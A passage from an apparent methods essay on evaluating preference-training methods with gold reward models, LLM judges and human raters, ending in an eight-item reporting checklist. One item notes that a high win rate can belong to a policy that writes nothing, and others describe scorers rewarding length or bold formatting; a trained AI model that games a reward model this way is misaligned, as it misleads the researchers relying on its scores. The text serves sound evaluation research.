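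Repeating the whole experiment with several gold models tests the labels as well as the scores, but takes much more compute. Agreement among three gold models is weaker evidence than it seems, because if two methods were equal and each gold model picked a winner at random, all three would pick the same one a quarter of the time. Each result therefore needs its own confidence interval, and averaging the three would hide any disagreement. The gold models may also share a bias, even if they come from different developers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which used a single model family, acknowledges that it can't separate the faults of LLM judges in general from those of that family. It adds that other studies report errors in the same directions across families.

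Human evaluation of only the final policies avoids this problem. At the price Dubois and colleagues paid, comparing five methods with a common reference on 805 instructions would cost about $1,200. But evaluating only the final policies leaves the rest of the curve untested, including whether the gold model indicated the right point to stop. Human results are also hard to reproduce. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts judge language models on executive decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available when new models appear. Publishing the answers and individual votes at least lets later researchers re-examine them.

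### What authors should report

Fiedler proposes a seven-item checklist for studies that use LLM judges, mostly about calibration and confidence intervals. Studies with a gold reward model need a somewhat different list. Reviewers can ask for the first five items in any paper because they require no new experiments.

1. The exact version, file hash and prompt format of the gold model, and the full prompt of any LLM judge. Changing the instruction weakened Skywork-Reward's preference for male pronouns.
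2. Which model labelled the data, which scored the results and which defined accuracy. LLM judges favoured students trained on their own labels, by an amount as large as many published improvements.
3. The base model and preference data of each, as far as the developer discloses them, and any overlap with the study's prompts. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models agreed closely, but they could share the errors of one data pipeline.
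4. The average length and formatting of each method's answers. ArmoRM nearly always gave the version with bold text the higher score.
5. A random sample of answers from each final policy, because a high win rate can belong to a policy that writes nothing.
6. The results under at least one unrelated scorer, including any that contradict the main finding. A two-proxy ensemble beat a single proxy on the gold score but lost to it under the Gemma judges.
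7. The number of human labels, how the researchers chose them and the corrected result with its interval, or a plain statement that there were none. Arena's own reward model gave misleading intervals for four models in five.
8. A claim no wider than the evidence. Without human labels or checkable answers, "scores higher under ArmoRM" is accurate, and "more helpful" is a guess.
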